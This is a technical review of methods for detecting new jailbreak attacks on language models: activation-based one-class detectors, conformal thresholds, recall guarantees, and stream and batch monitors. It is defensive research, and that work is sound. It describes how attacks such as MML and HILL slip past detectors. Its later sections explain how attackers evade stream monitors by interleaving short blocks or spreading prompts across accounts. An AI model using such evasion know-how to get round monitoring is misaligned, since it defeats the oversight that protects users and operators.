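On 528 jailbreaks and 218 benign inputs, JailDAM reached an AUROC of 0.955, against 0.851 for the next-best detector. Without the memory updates, AUROC on the three jailbreak benchmarks was 0.904, 0.838 and 0.853. Two tables report different results with the updates, so their benefit is unclear. For JailBreakV-28K, one gives 0.947 and the other 0.873. The benign inputs all came from one benchmark, MM-Vet, so the test couldn't show how JailDAM classifies unfamiliar benign inputs. Other researchers later retested it on such inputs.

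*Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a one-class detector on activations. Liang and colleagues first trained a linear probe at each layer on 100 pairs of safe and unsafe questions, with matching images but no jailbreaks. Each probe estimates the probability that the model represents the input as unsafe at that layer. Liang and colleagues kept only the layers where the probe was at least 90% accurate on 100 further pairs, so each input became a list of probabilities, one per kept layer. They then trained an autoencoder on the lists for 320 safe inputs and used its reconstruction error as the score.

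The test covered six attacks on three models and used safe and unsafe questions from different datasets than training. Average AUROC was 0.982 on LLaVA, 0.984 on Qwen2.5-VL and 0.971 on CogVLM. At a 1% false positive rate, average recall was only 49%, 76% and 72%, respectively. Recall was zero on all three models for MML, an attack that encrypts a request and has the model decode it using both text and an image.

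MML's AUROC on LLaVA was nevertheless 0.965. At a looser threshold, which about 10% of held-out safe inputs exceed, the F1 score (a combination of recall and the share of alarms that are correct) was 0.955, which requires recall of at least 91%. So most MML attacks scored above nearly all the safe inputs, but below the few highest. Recall at a 1% false positive rate depends heavily on those few, because the held-out set had only about 100 safe inputs and that rate allows a single false alarm.

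When Liang and colleagues removed the probes and trained the autoencoder on raw activations from all layers, performance fell more than in any of their other variants. This variant was a strictly one-class detector on the target model's activations. The drop is evidence against using reconstruction error on raw activations, although 320 examples are very few for so many dimensions. Raw activations also reflect grammar, topic and tone, so most of what makes an input unusual has nothing to do with safety. The probes discard much of that variation, but they may also discard information that would reveal a new attack.

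T3, the system in *Trust The Typical*, uses no harmful data at all. Ganguly and colleagues argue that attackers can always find new forms of harm, so a defender should model safe use instead. They collected about 40,000 safe prompts, mainly instructions and questions from public datasets, and passed them through three sentence encoders. For each encoder, T3 computes four features of a new prompt:

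- whether it falls inside the neighbourhood of any safe reference prompt, where a neighbourhood is a ball reaching that prompt's k-th nearest fellow reference prompt;
- how many of these neighbourhoods contain it;
- what share of the reference prompts fall inside its own neighbourhood, a ball reaching its k-th nearest neighbour among the other prompts being tested;
- whether any reference prompt falls inside that ball.

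A Gaussian mixture or one-class SVM, fitted to these features for safe prompts, gives the final score.

The last two features depend on which other prompts T3 is testing. In a batch full of similar attacks, an attack's nearest neighbours are other attacks, so its ball is small and may contain no reference prompts. If the attack is instead alone in a batch of n prompts, its ball reaches the k-th nearest benign prompt and contains about km/n of the m reference prompts on average, since both sets of benign prompts come from the same distribution. This is true wherever the attack lies, so the two features cannot distinguish it from a benign prompt. Removing them raised the error rate on four harm benchmarks from between 0.1% and 1.6% to between 21% and 35%. When attacks are rare, the error rate is probably closer to the higher figures.

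Ganguly and colleagues define that error rate as the share of safe prompts flagged when the detector catches 95% of harmful ones. But several of their results fit the reverse definition, the share of harmful prompts accepted when the detector accepts 95% of safe ones. For example, a test with 250 safe prompts and 46 attacks had a reported rate of 4.35%, which matches 2 of the 46 attacks but no whole number of the 250 safe prompts. If the reverse definition applies to all the results, T3's recall at a 5% false positive rate was 83–84% on AdvBench, 33–42% on HarmBench and 12–22% on BeaverTails, depending on which of its two final models was used.

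### Unusual is not the same as harmful

All these detectors treat unusual activations as a sign of harm, which can lead to two kinds of error. They can flag a harmless input that differs from the benign data they were fitted on, such as a cooking question in Swahili sent to a detector fitted on English prompts. They can also miss an attack whose activations resemble the benign data.

Several of T3's tests could not reveal errors on unfamiliar benign inputs. AUROC stayed between 0.977 and 0.982 on harmful prompts in 14 languages, but the test had no matching set of harmless prompts in each language. A detector that flagged any Korean text would have done well on the Korean prompts. The test on WildGuardMix, a collection of safe and unsafe prompts, counted every adversarially worded prompt as harmful, including those labelled harmless, so flagging an odd but harmless prompt improved the score.

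A developer can reduce these false alarms by adding the missing kinds of prompt to the benign data. Ganguly and colleagues fitted T3 to 3,500 prompts from OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. T3 then separated 1,500 other harmless prompts from 600 toxic ones with an AUROC of up to 0.934.

Adding benign data can also lower recall, because the detector then accepts a wider range of inputs. Zhang and colleagues measured this on existing detectors, most of them not one-class, with thresholds set for a 5% false positive rate on ordinary prompts. SelfDefend, which uses a second language model as a judge, flagged 55% of harmless OR-Bench prompts. Adding such prompts to its training data, labelled as benign, cut this to 26%, and its recall on one attack method stayed at 99%. SaP, which marks out a safe region in activation space, went from flagging 3% to 1%, but its recall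 fell from 73% to 41%. A quarter of MTK's benign reference prompts were of this kind, and it flagged 2% with 95% recall.

A detector can also measure unusualness only in respects that matter for safety, as *Learning to Detect* does with its probes. *Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026) separates a prompt's goal from its framing within the model's activations and looks for anomalies only in the framing. A harmless prompt on a new topic should then be less likely to raise an alarm, though one with a new framing still could. Developers can also narrow the application. A mathematics tutoring app can reject philosophy questions whether or not they are harmful, and Ganguly and colleagues found that nearly all the methods they tried separated mathematics from unrelated subjects very well. A general assistant can't restrict its subjects this way, but it can send flagged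 prompts to a slower check instead of refusing them.

None of these measures catches an ordinary-looking attack, and extra benign data can make such an attack harder to detect. The table gives AUROC for simple scores on sentence-encoder vectors and for T3 with a one-class SVM, all fitted only to safe prompts.

| Harmful prompts from | Mahalanobis distance | Nearest neighbour | T3 |
|---|---|---|---|
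| AdvBench | 0.272 | 0.425 | 0.958 |
| HarmBench | 0.415 | 0.560 | 0.810 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.536 | 0.672 | 0.862 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.224 | 0.379 | 0.759 |
| BeaverTails | 0.252 | 0.221 | 0.608 |
| XSTest | 0.229 | 0.450 | 0.580 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means that the detector usually rated the harmful prompt as more ordinary than the safe one. Mahalanobis distance, which had worked well on toxic text, fell below 0.5 on five of the six sets, probably because plainly worded harmful requests are short and grammatical, like many of the safe instructions, whereas toxic comments look nothing like instructions. T3 did better on every set, though its batch-dependent features may account for part of the gain.

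T3 also did well on HILL, an attack that rewrites harmful requests as a student's questions, with an AUROC of 0.98 on the 46 prompts mentioned above. But all the safe prompts in that test came from one general instruction dataset, so T3 may have detected either the harmful intent or just the unfamiliar style. If it detected only the style, it would flag real students too. Ganguly and colleagues also tested pairs of preferred and rejected chatbot replies that often differed by only a few words, and every method scored close to chance. They attribute this to the large amount of toxic language in the "safe" replies, and conclude that the approach works only where safe and harmful text occupy separate regions.

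## Setting the alarm threshold with a guarantee

Every detector described so far produces a score, and its builder has to decide how high the score must be to trigger an alarm. Conformal calibration uses benign prompts to set a threshold that provably limits the false positive rate. Another method limits the share of unseen attacks that get through, but it requires facts about those attacks that an operator rarely has.

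### The rank argument

Suppose a builder has fitted a score s and will not change it. The builder then scores n benign prompts that played no part in the fitting. For a new prompt with activation h, the conformal p-value is

p(h) = (1 + number of calibration prompts scoring at least s(h)) ÷ (n + 1).

If four of 999 calibration prompts score at least as high as the new prompt, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005. A small p-value means that few benign prompts look as unusual as the new one. The p-value is not the probability that the new prompt is benign.

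Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, explain why this limits false alarms. Their explanation applies if the new prompt is benign too and all 1,000 prompts are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. When the scores are ranked from highest to lowest without ties, the new prompt is equally likely to hold each of the 1,000 ranks, and its p-value is its rank divided by 1,000. So p is 0.01 or less only if the new prompt ranks in the top ten, which has a probability of 1%. Ties can only lower this probability, because the formula counts every tied calibration prompt as at least as unusual as the new one.

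A detector that raises an alarm at p ≤ 0.01 therefore flags a fresh benign prompt at most 1% of the time. The proof uses only ranks, so it holds for a Mahalanobis distance, a reconstruction error or any other score, in any number of dimensions. The rule is equivalent to flagging every prompt that scores above the tenth-highest calibration prompt. With fewer than 99 calibration prompts, p is always above 0.01, so the detector never raises an alarm.

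Tied scores can make the rule much stricter than intended. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) applied the rule to classifiers that flag phishing and spam emails. GPT-4o, prompted for a probability, gave only ten distinct values. With a 1% target for false positives, the conformal threshold flagged 0.1% of legitimate emails and caught 56.4% of phishing and spam. A conventionally tuned threshold caught 88.7% but flagged 1.5% of legitimate emails, and no threshold lay between the two. A fine-tuned BERT model, which gave 1,176 distinct values, caught 99.5% with 0.6% false positives. Scores computed from activations are usually as fine-grained as BERT's.

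The 1% limit applies to the false positive rate averaged over possible calibration sets, but an operator has only one set. Bates and colleagues warn that an unlucky set can leave the false positive rate above the target for as long as the operator uses it. With 999 calibration prompts and no ties, the true rate exceeds 1% for about 46% of calibration sets and exceeds 1.5% for about 7%. To be 95% sure of staying below 1%, the operator would have to flag only prompts that score above the fifth-highest calibration score. This halves the average false positive rate to 0.5% but lowers recall somewhat. The proof also covers only one prompt at a time. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, compute conformal p-values from activations and accumulate them over a stream of prompts, which requires further assumptions.

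### Why the limit doesn't extend to recall

If an unseen attack produces scores with the same distribution as benign scores, the rank argument applies to the attack as well, and the detector flags it at most 1% of the time. A detector that gave each prompt a random score would meet the guarantee, with a false positive rate and recall of 1% each. Recall can be even lower if attacks look more ordinary than benign prompts, as plainly worded harmful requests did under Mahalanobis distance in tests by Ganguly and colleagues.

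Bista and colleagues state that their guarantee does not cover recall. With scores from Claude Sonnet 4, conformal calibration lowered the false positive rate from 4.0% to 0.8% and recall from 93.8% to 87.5%. Calibration changed the threshold but not the ranking of emails. The operator can therefore learn from benign data how many false alarms to expect, but needs examples of attacks to find out how well the detector catches them.

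### When exchangeability fails

The guarantee no longer holds when later prompts differ systematically from the calibration prompts. Piet and colleagues expect benign requests to change as people get used to what chatbots can do. The calibration prompts can also be unrepresentative from the start, because operators use prompts that someone has confirmed as benign, and these are not a random sample of benign traffic. A model update changes the activations, so the operator must recompute the calibration scores after each update.

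Attacks mislabelled as benign in the calibration set can raise the threshold and make the detector miss similar attacks. If 100 of the 999 calibration prompts were mislabelled attacks of one type, all scoring above the benign prompts, the threshold would be the tenth-highest attack score, and the detector would catch only about a tenth of later attacks of that type.

The larger the shift, the more the false positive rate can rise. Bista and colleagues measure the shift by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If that distance is ε, the limit on the false positive rate rises from 1% to 1% + ε. For example, if 5% of benign traffic is of a new kind and the detector flags all of it, the false positive rate is close to 6%. In their tests, the BERT classifier calibrated to a 1% target on legitimate emails from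 one collection flagged 2.1% of legitimate emails from another.

Jailbreak detectors have done worse. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, then applied them to benign prompts from real chatbot users. MTK, the rank-based detector, flagged 23.6% of these prompts on Llama-2, 11.6% on Llama-3, 27.2% on Mistral and 25.2% on Vicuna. With 200 calibration prompts, chance alone would rarely push a 5% rate above 9%, so most of the excess must come from the change in prompts. At the same thresholds, MTK's average recall was 96.5% on Llama-2 and 93.3% on Llama-3, but the high false positive rates make these figures much less impressive. Calibrating on real users' prompts brought false positives closer to the target but left large gaps in recall for some attack families.

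### The base rate

Even a false positive rate of exactly 1% can make alarms nearly worthless if attacks are rare. Let π be the share of prompts that are attacks, r the recall and f the false positive rate. By Bayes' theorem, the share of alarms that are real attacks is

πr ÷ (πr + (1 − π)f).

Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, recall is 70% and the false positive rate is 1%. A million prompts contain 100 attacks. The detector catches 70 of them and also flags 9,999 benign prompts, so only about 0.7% of its alarms are real. Perfect recall would raise this to just 1%. For half the alarms to be real at 70% recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.007%. Guaranteeing that rate by the rank argument takes more than 14,000 benign calibration prompts, and with the minimum number, the detector could flag only prompts that outscored all of them.

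*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes the same calculation for computer break-ins, assuming that 20 out of a million daily log records come from intruders. With 70% recall and one false alarm per 100,000 records, about 58% of alarms would be real. With one false alarm per 1,000 records, only about 2% would be real even with perfect recall, and Axelsson expected security staff to start ignoring the alarms.

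Bista and colleagues' results look far better partly because they assumed that 2% of emails were malicious. On that assumption, 77.6% of the BERT classifier's alarms were correct. If one email in 10,000 were malicious, fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct at the same recall and false positive rate.

False alarms matter less if they trigger only a minor response, such as a slower second check. Bista and colleagues propose letting through emails with p above 0.10, automatically blocking those with p at or below 0.005, and having people review the rest. The rank argument limits both the share of legitimate emails that are blocked and the share that are either reviewed or blocked.

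### A guarantee on recall

Limiting missed attacks requires some information about the attacks, because benign prompts alone don't show how attacks will score. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) obtains that information from unlabelled data. Its guarantee is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning that it holds with high probability and up to a small error. The paper's motivating example is a survey of freshwater insects. Biologists have clean examples of the known species and new samples that also contain unknown ones, and they may have a reasonable estimate of how common the unknown species are.

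For a jailbreak detector, the clean sample would be benign prompts and the mixed sample would be live traffic, in which a share a of the prompts are unseen attacks. Let F_clean(t), F_mixed(t) and F_unseen(t) be the shares of each group that score t or lower. Since the traffic is a mixture,

F_mixed(t) = (1 − a) F_clean(t) + a F_unseen(t),

and rearranging gives

F_unseen(t) = (F_mixed(t) − (1 − a) F_clean(t)) ÷ a.

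If the detector flags everything above t, F_unseen(t) is the share of unseen attacks it misses. The operator can compute this share without identifying any attacks.

For example, suppose a is 0.1, and 95% of the clean sample and 87% of the traffic score at or below the threshold. Of 1,000 prompts in the traffic, 870 score at or below it. Of those 870, 855 are benign (95% of the 900 benign prompts). The other 15 must be unseen attacks, so the detector misses 15% of the 100 attacks.

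The algorithm repeats this calculation at every observed score. To minimize false alarms, it picks the highest threshold at which the estimated miss rate stays within a target q, such as 5%. The recall guarantee holds however poor the detector is, but a poor detector will need a low threshold and will flag many benign prompts. Conformal calibration instead limits false alarms and does not guarantee recall.

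### The cost of rarity

The formula divides by a, so it magnifies any error in the estimated curves. The required sample size grows even faster, roughly as 1/a². Liu and colleagues prove that the miss rate is at most q + ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if each of the two samples contains more than

n = ½ ln(2 ÷ (1 − √(1 − δ))) × (1/ε)² × ((2 − a)/a)²

items. The last factor comes from the subtraction. To estimate F_unseen within ε, it is enough to know both other curves within aε/(2 − a) at every score. If a is 0.1 and ε is 0.05, that tolerance is only 0.0026. The table uses ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, so a target miss rate of 5% becomes a guaranteed recall of 90%, with 95% confidence.

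| Share of unseen items, a | Error in the miss rate if F_mixed is off by 0.005 | Items needed in each sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 315,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 35 million |
| 0.0001 | 50, so the estimate is meaningless | 350 billion |

The bound is loose. Liu and colleagues tested the algorithm on artificial data, with known items drawn from a nine-dimensional Gaussian and unseen items shifted in three or four of the dimensions. The target recall was 95%. When unseen items made up 1% of the mixture, average recall was 71% with 100 items in each sample and 92% with 10,000. When they made up 10%, it was 91% and 95%. With a 1% share and 10,000 items, 95 of the 100 runs reached a recall of at least about 85%. The theorem would have required 9.3 million items in each sample to guarantee that.

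On real data, the main problem was false alarms. Across six standard datasets, the false positive rate ranged from 3.6% to 26.9% at a target recall of 95%. On Tiny ImageNet, an image collection with 200 known classes and 800 unseen ones, the target recall was 98% and the unseen share was 10%. The algorithm reached 92.6% recall and flagged 67.7% of the known images. The detector there used a neural network's confidence, which did not separate the unseen classes well.

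### Do jailbreaks meet the conditions?

An operator doesn't know what share of traffic consists of unseen attacks. Liu and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds with an upper bound on that share, provided that unseen items do not tend to score lower than known ones. In the example above, an operator who used 0.2 in place of the true 0.1 would estimate a miss rate of 55% instead of 15%, and would lower the threshold. This would protect recall but greatly increase false positives.

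If the operator uses a′ in place of a, the estimated miss rate is (1 − a/a′) F_clean + (a/a′) F_unseen. Suppose a′ is twice a and the detector separates attacks from benign prompts perfectly. The operator must then lower F_clean to 10% to bring the estimate down to 5%, which means flagging 90% of benign prompts. The operator has to flag so many because half of the prompts counted as attacks are, in effect, benign.

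Hand-checking a sample of traffic would not give a tight enough bound on the share of unseen attacks. If reviewers found no unseen attack in 3,000 random prompts, they could be 95% confident that the share was below about 0.1%. If the true share were 0.01%, this bound would be ten times too high and the detector would have to flag at least 94% of benign prompts. The reviewers would also have to recognise a kind of attack that nobody had described.

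The operator also can't simply estimate the share from the two samples. In *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories*, Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2022) explain that any larger share fits the same data equally well, because some of the known items could be relabelled as unseen. Without further assumptions about the data, there is no useful upper confidence bound. They tested nine estimators on artificial data with unseen shares of 10%, 20% and 40%, and found that several worked well with enough data. Most such estimators compute the smallest share consistent with the data. They therefore count attacks that score like benign prompts as benign, which makes the estimate too low when attacks are hard to detect. Even a small underestimate can greatly distort the estimated miss rate. In the example, using 0.09 instead of 0.1 lowers it from 15% to 6%.

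Chat traffic also contains unfamiliar benign inputs, and the method can't tell them from attacks. Its recall guarantee applies to everything absent from the clean sample as a group. If nine in ten of those inputs are harmless, a detector that catches 95% of the group could still miss half the attacks.

The last condition is that future unseen items come from the same distribution as those already in the traffic. Their share may change, so a surge in an existing attack would not break the guarantee, but a new attack method would. Liu and colleagues themselves call the assumption of a fixed distribution "not appropriate for adversarial settings", and biologists can rely on it only because insects don't adapt to the survey.

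The condition may hold for a while once an exploit is circulating, because people copy popular jailbreaks. A provider could in principle use its own traffic to set a threshold for those copies. Outside researchers couldn't check the result because, as Piet and colleagues note, privacy restrictions keep them from seeing that traffic. But the guarantee does not apply to the first uses of a new method, which happen before any traffic sample contains it.

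## Noticing a new attack method in a stream of prompts

A new attack method usually produces many prompts, because attackers vary them and other people copy the ones that work. A difference too small to notice in one prompt can become obvious across many. Suppose 10% of benign prompts have a conformal p-value of 0.1 or less, but 30% of prompts from a new method do. One such p-value is weak evidence of an attack, but 100 prompts from the new method would include about 30 of them, whereas 100 benign prompts would include about 10, with a standard deviation of 3.

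### How Persist-3 compares a stream with known methods

Qian and colleagues built Persist-3 to find new methods in a stream of attacks. Its reference data are known attacks, not benign prompts, and it raises an alarm when no single known method explains the recent prompts. It doesn't test for harm, so a stream of cooking questions, which don't resemble any known attack, would probably set it off too.

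The builder first runs PCA on activations from all the known methods together and keeps at most 32 directions. In that smaller space, each known method gets its own mean, covariance matrix (with shrinkage) and set of held-out calibration prompts. Persist-3 then processes each new prompt in five steps:

1. It computes the prompt's squared Mahalanobis distance from each known method.
2. It converts each distance to a conformal p-value, using that method's calibration prompts.
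3. It takes −ln p as the evidence against that method. A p-value of 0.5 gives 0.7, and one of 0.01 gives 4.6.
4. It averages the evidence against each method over the last ten prompts and keeps the smallest average, which belongs to the known method that explains them best.
5. It raises an alarm if the smallest average has reached a threshold τ three times in a row.

Prompts from a known method average about 1 against that method. The invented streams below use two known methods, A and B, and a threshold of 2.386, which comes from one of the paper's main experiments.

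| Last ten prompts | Evidence against A | Evidence against B | Smaller value | Crosses the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten from A | 1.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 | No |
| Five from A, then five from B | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | Yes |
| Ten from a new method unlike either | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | Yes |
| Ten from a new method similar to A | 1.5 | 5.0 | 1.5 | No |

The second stream crosses the threshold even though both its methods are known, because all ten prompts are matched to a single method. Taking the minimum for each prompt before averaging would avoid this, but when Qian and colleagues tried that order, the detection rate for new methods fell from 45% to 40%.

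Requiring three crossings filters out brief chance crossings, so the builder can lower the threshold without adding false alarms. Under the same limits on false alarms, Persist-3 detected 21% of new methods with one crossing, 47% with three and 52% with four. The average delay rose from about eight prompts to ten.

### What the bounds guarantee

The false-alarm bound applies when all the prompts behind a decision come from one known method. With ten-prompt windows and three crossings, there are 12 such prompts. Let μ be the average evidence that the method's prompts give against the method itself, and let b = ln(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration prompts. No prompt can give more evidence than b. The probability of an alarm at a given step is then at most

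exp(−21.95 (τ − μ)² ÷ b²),

provided that τ exceeds μ. With 999 calibration prompts, b is 6.91. If μ is 1 and τ is 2.386, the bound is 41%, which is too high to be useful. The true probability should be far lower. If the p-values were independent and uniform, a single window would cross this threshold only about 0.05% of the time. The bound is loose because it uses only the range of the evidence and ignores its distribution. It also covers one step, not a whole stream, so the builder has to rely on tests with known methods to find the actual false-alarm rate.

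The detection bound depends on how far a new method lies from the known ones. For each known method, take the average evidence that the new method's prompts give against it and subtract τ. The smallest of these margins is the nearest-source separation, Δ. If Δ is positive and the prompts behind the decision all come from the new method, the probability of an alarm is at least

1 − LK exp(−2WΔ² ÷ b²),

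where W is the window length, L the number of crossings and K the number of known methods. For simplicity, this version assumes equally large calibration sets. The table uses ten known methods with 999 calibration prompts each, three crossings and a threshold of 2.386.

| Separation Δ | Typical p-value against the nearest known method | Guaranteed detection, 10-prompt window | Window needed to guarantee 95% |
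|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.034 | None | 153 prompts |
| 2 | 0.012 | None | 39 prompts |
| 3 | 0.0046 | 31% | 17 prompts |
| 4 | 0.0017 | 96% | 10 prompts |

Typical p-values here are geometric means. Even for a method whose prompts typically have a p-value of 0.0046 against the closest known method, the bound guarantees only 31% detection. Actual detection could be much better, because this bound, too, uses only the range of the evidence.

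The nearest known method matters most, because the theorem gives no guarantee if the new method's margin against it is negative, even if the margin against nine other known methods is 4. An operator can't calculate the separation in advance, because that requires prompts from the new method. The theorem describes which attacks a stream detector should catch, but it doesn't guarantee a level of recall on future attacks.

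### Detection of held-out methods

Qian and colleagues tested Persist-3 on eleven attack methods, ranging from optimised suffixes to human-written prompts, and four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They held out one method at a time and treated the others as known. Varying the model, held-out method, source of harmful requests and random split gave 330 configurations.

In the main test, each stream had 500 prompts from a known method followed by 500 from the held-out method. The thresholds allowed alarms on at most 1% of validation streams from a single known method and at most 5% of those that switched between two known methods. Persist-3 detected the new method in 45.8% of streams, with a 95% confidence interval of 34% to 63%. It raised no alarm on any of 1,835 test streams from a single known method.

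A cumulative detector, SR-DKW, found 64.8% of new methods (interval 49% to 79%), also without a false alarm on those 1,835 streams. For each prompt, it takes the largest p-value across the known methods and adds an allowance for calibration error. It then uses the result, p, to update a running total:

R_new = (1 + R_old) × (1 + λ(1 − 2p)),

where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. If λ is 1, a p-value of 0.1 multiplies the total (plus one) by 1.8, and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.2. A long run of slightly unusual prompts can therefore raise an alarm even if no ten of them would. When Qian and colleagues limited SR-DKW to the last ten prompts, its detection rate fell to 37.7%.

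The long memory has drawbacks. Qian and colleagues do not prove a guarantee for SR-DKW, and its false alarms build up as a stream grows. In another test with fixed thresholds, SR-DKW raised false alarms on none of the known-method streams of 40 prompts, but on 14.8% of those with 1,000 prompts. For Persist-3, the rate rose from 0.05% to 1.0%. An operator who uses SR-DKW needs to set its threshold for the length of the stream being monitored.

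Across the eleven held-out methods, estimated nearest-source separation correlated at 0.98 with Persist-3's detection rate. This fits the theory, but a close relationship is to be expected because both quantities come from the same p-values. The overall detection rate is less certain, because Qian and colleagues designed the original data split after seeing earlier results on held-out methods. They then fixed a new protocol before splitting the same prompts again. On streams with 40 prompts per method, the detection rate was 46.7% with the first split and 41.4% with the second.

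### The value of an alarm

An alarm is useful only if it changes how later prompts are handled. Qian and colleagues replayed recorded attacks on Llama-2-7B-chat through two existing prompt-level detectors: MTK, which reads activations, and Prompt Guard 2, a text classifier from Meta. Once Persist-3 or SR-DKW raised an alarm, every later prompt in that stream went to a stricter review. The table covers streams that switched from a known method to a new one. "Successful attacks" are those that originally got the model to produce harmful output.

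| System | Successful attacks blocked | Extra prompts escalated | Extra attacks blocked per 100 extra escalations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK alone | 39.7% | – | – |
| MTK with Persist-3 | 47.1% | 8.0% | 7.3 |
| MTK with SR-DKW | 49.7% | 10.9% | 7.7 |
| Prompt Guard 2 alone | 30.4% | – | – |
| Prompt Guard 2 with Persist-3 | 37.4% | 12.1% | 5.3 |
| Prompt Guard 2 with SR-DKW | 40.0% | 16.1% | 5.8 |

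Each additional blocked attack required 13 to 19 extra escalations. The replay contained only attack prompts, so it doesn't measure how often benign users would face the stricter review. The result also depends on the assumption that the review stops every attack it receives.

The increase in blocked attacks is weaker evidence for novelty detection than it looks. Under this policy, adding a second alarm of any kind cannot lower the block rate. As a control, Qian and colleagues replaced the novelty evidence with each detector's own risk score, averaged over ten prompts, and this blocked no additional attacks. But the control was limited to raising alarms on at most 5% of validation streams that switched between known methods, while Persist-3 raised alarms on 10.3% of them. A fair comparison would give both the same limit.

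### When p-values cannot reveal a new method

Longer streams help only if the new method's p-values are distributed differently from those of known methods. Each prompt produces a list of p-values, one per known method. Qian and colleagues prove that if prompts are independent and these lists have the same distribution under a new method as under a known one, no detector that uses only the lists can tell the two methods apart, however long the stream is.

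The projection to 32 dimensions can cause this. If a new method differs from a known one only along the directions that PCA dropped, their projected activations have the same distribution, and so do their p-values. Keeping more directions may not help. In the experiments, detection rose from 35% with 8 dimensions to 47% with 32, but did not improve further with 64. The two methods' activations may also be similar before projection, for instance because of feature collapse.

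Persist-3 can miss a new method even when the full lists of p-values differ. Suppose activations from known method A spread evenly in all directions around their mean, while those from a new method all lie on one side of that mean, at the same distances from it. The p-values against A then have the same distribution for both methods. The p-values against another known method, B, may reveal the difference, but Persist-3 keeps only the smallest average, so it treats the new prompts as consistent with A and raises no alarm.

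Such a miss does not necessarily let the attack through, because a prompt-level detector trained on A may also catch a method that resembles A. Conversely, Persist-3 may flag an attack as new even when the prompt-level detector classifies it as benign, but only if something has already identified the stream as attack traffic.

### Who sends the prompts, and in what order

The theorems assume that the attacker uses one method for a stretch of prompts, then perhaps switches to another. Within each stretch, the prompts must be independent draws from one distribution. The experiments largely met this assumption because Qian and colleagues built most streams by drawing prompts at random from a pool. But real attackers often revise a prompt in response to the model's last reply, so successive prompts depend on one another.

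An operator would also have to sort traffic into suitable streams, because mixing all users together would interleave different known methods and cause false alarms. Persist-3 raised a false alarm on 2.7% of streams that switched between known methods every 40 prompts, and on 61% of streams that switched every five prompts.

Separating traffic by account reduces the mixing but gives attackers other ways to hide. In another test, Qian and colleagues alternated blocks of prompts from a new method with blocks from known ones. Persist-3 raised an alarm during 45% of the new-method blocks when each block had 12 prompts, but only 8% when each had three. It still raised at least one alarm during a new-method block in 61% of the streams with three-prompt blocks. An attacker who could observe the detector and time the switches might evade detection more often, and neither the theorems nor the test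 covers that case.

Attackers can also spread their prompts over many accounts, so that no single stream contains much evidence. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes a monitor for cyber misuse by AI agents that groups related conversations into clusters, sums the highest suspicion scores in each and flags clusters whose sum exceeds a calibrated threshold. With ten benign conversations for every attack conversation, it detected 81–87% of attack campaigns while flagging 2.4–3.1% of benign conversations. A standard monitor detected 75% while flagging 2.7%. The method works only if the pieces of an attack are similar enough to cluster and benign traffic does not overwhelm them.

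### Attacks diluted by benign traffic

*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, compares the activations of a batch of incoming prompts with those of an attack-free reference set, without requiring anyone to isolate the attacks first. The two-sample test checks whether the two sets of activations differ too much to have plausibly come from the same distribution. The paper tests prompts in batches because attackers who repeatedly revise their prompts can evade even the strongest defences that check prompts one at a time.

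This problem is much harder than the one Persist-3 addresses, because prompts from the new method are mixed with benign traffic. In the opening example, 30% of prompts from the new method had low p-values, against 10% of benign prompts. If the stream contains only the new method, about 20 prompts are enough to put the expected number of low p-values three standard deviations above the benign average. The required number is inversely proportional to the square of the new method's share of traffic, so it rises to about 200,000 prompts when that share is 1%.

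A standard two-sample test, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), faces the same difficulty. It uses a kernel to measure similarity between activations:

MMD² = (average similarity within the batch) + (average similarity within the reference) − 2 × (average similarity between the two).

If attacks make up a fraction *a* of the traffic, the true value of MMD² is *a*² times its value for attacks alone, so at 1% it is 10,000 times smaller. MMD can still work when suspicious queries arrive together. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) applies it to batches of queries to catch people who copy a model by querying it repeatedly. The operator sets the alarm threshold using benign batches, and an alarm applies to the whole batch, not to particular queries.

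An adaptive test searches for the region where the batch differs most from the reference. Suppose one small region contains 30% of the attacks but only 0.01% of benign prompts. In a batch of 10,000 prompts that includes 100 attacks, about 31 prompts will fall in that region, compared with about one in an entirely benign batch. Counting low p-values in the same batch would give about 1,020 instead of 1,000, a difference well within ordinary variation.

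Grosso, Hindupur and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies*, describe an adaptive test called SparKer that shows how such a search can work. SparKer learns a function f(h) that is positive where the batch has more points than the reference predicts, negative where it has fewer and zero where they match. It builds f from a small number of Gaussian bumps. These start wide, so that they can explore the space, and narrow during training as they settle on regions of imbalance. Competition between the bumps keeps them from all settling on the same region. The test score is

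t = 2 [Σ f(h) over the batch − w Σ (e^f(h) − 1) over the reference],

where w adjusts for the different sizes of the two samples. If the reference predicts 10 prompts in a region and the batch has 40, the best value of f there is ln 4, and the region adds about 51 to the score. If the batch has 12, it adds only about 0.4.

A search like this will always find some imbalance, even between two benign samples. Grosso and colleagues therefore repeat the entire procedure, including training f, on many anomaly-free samples. The p-value of a new batch is the share of those samples that score higher. Because these repeated runs include the same search, chance fluctuations make real anomalies harder to find but do not raise the false-alarm rate.

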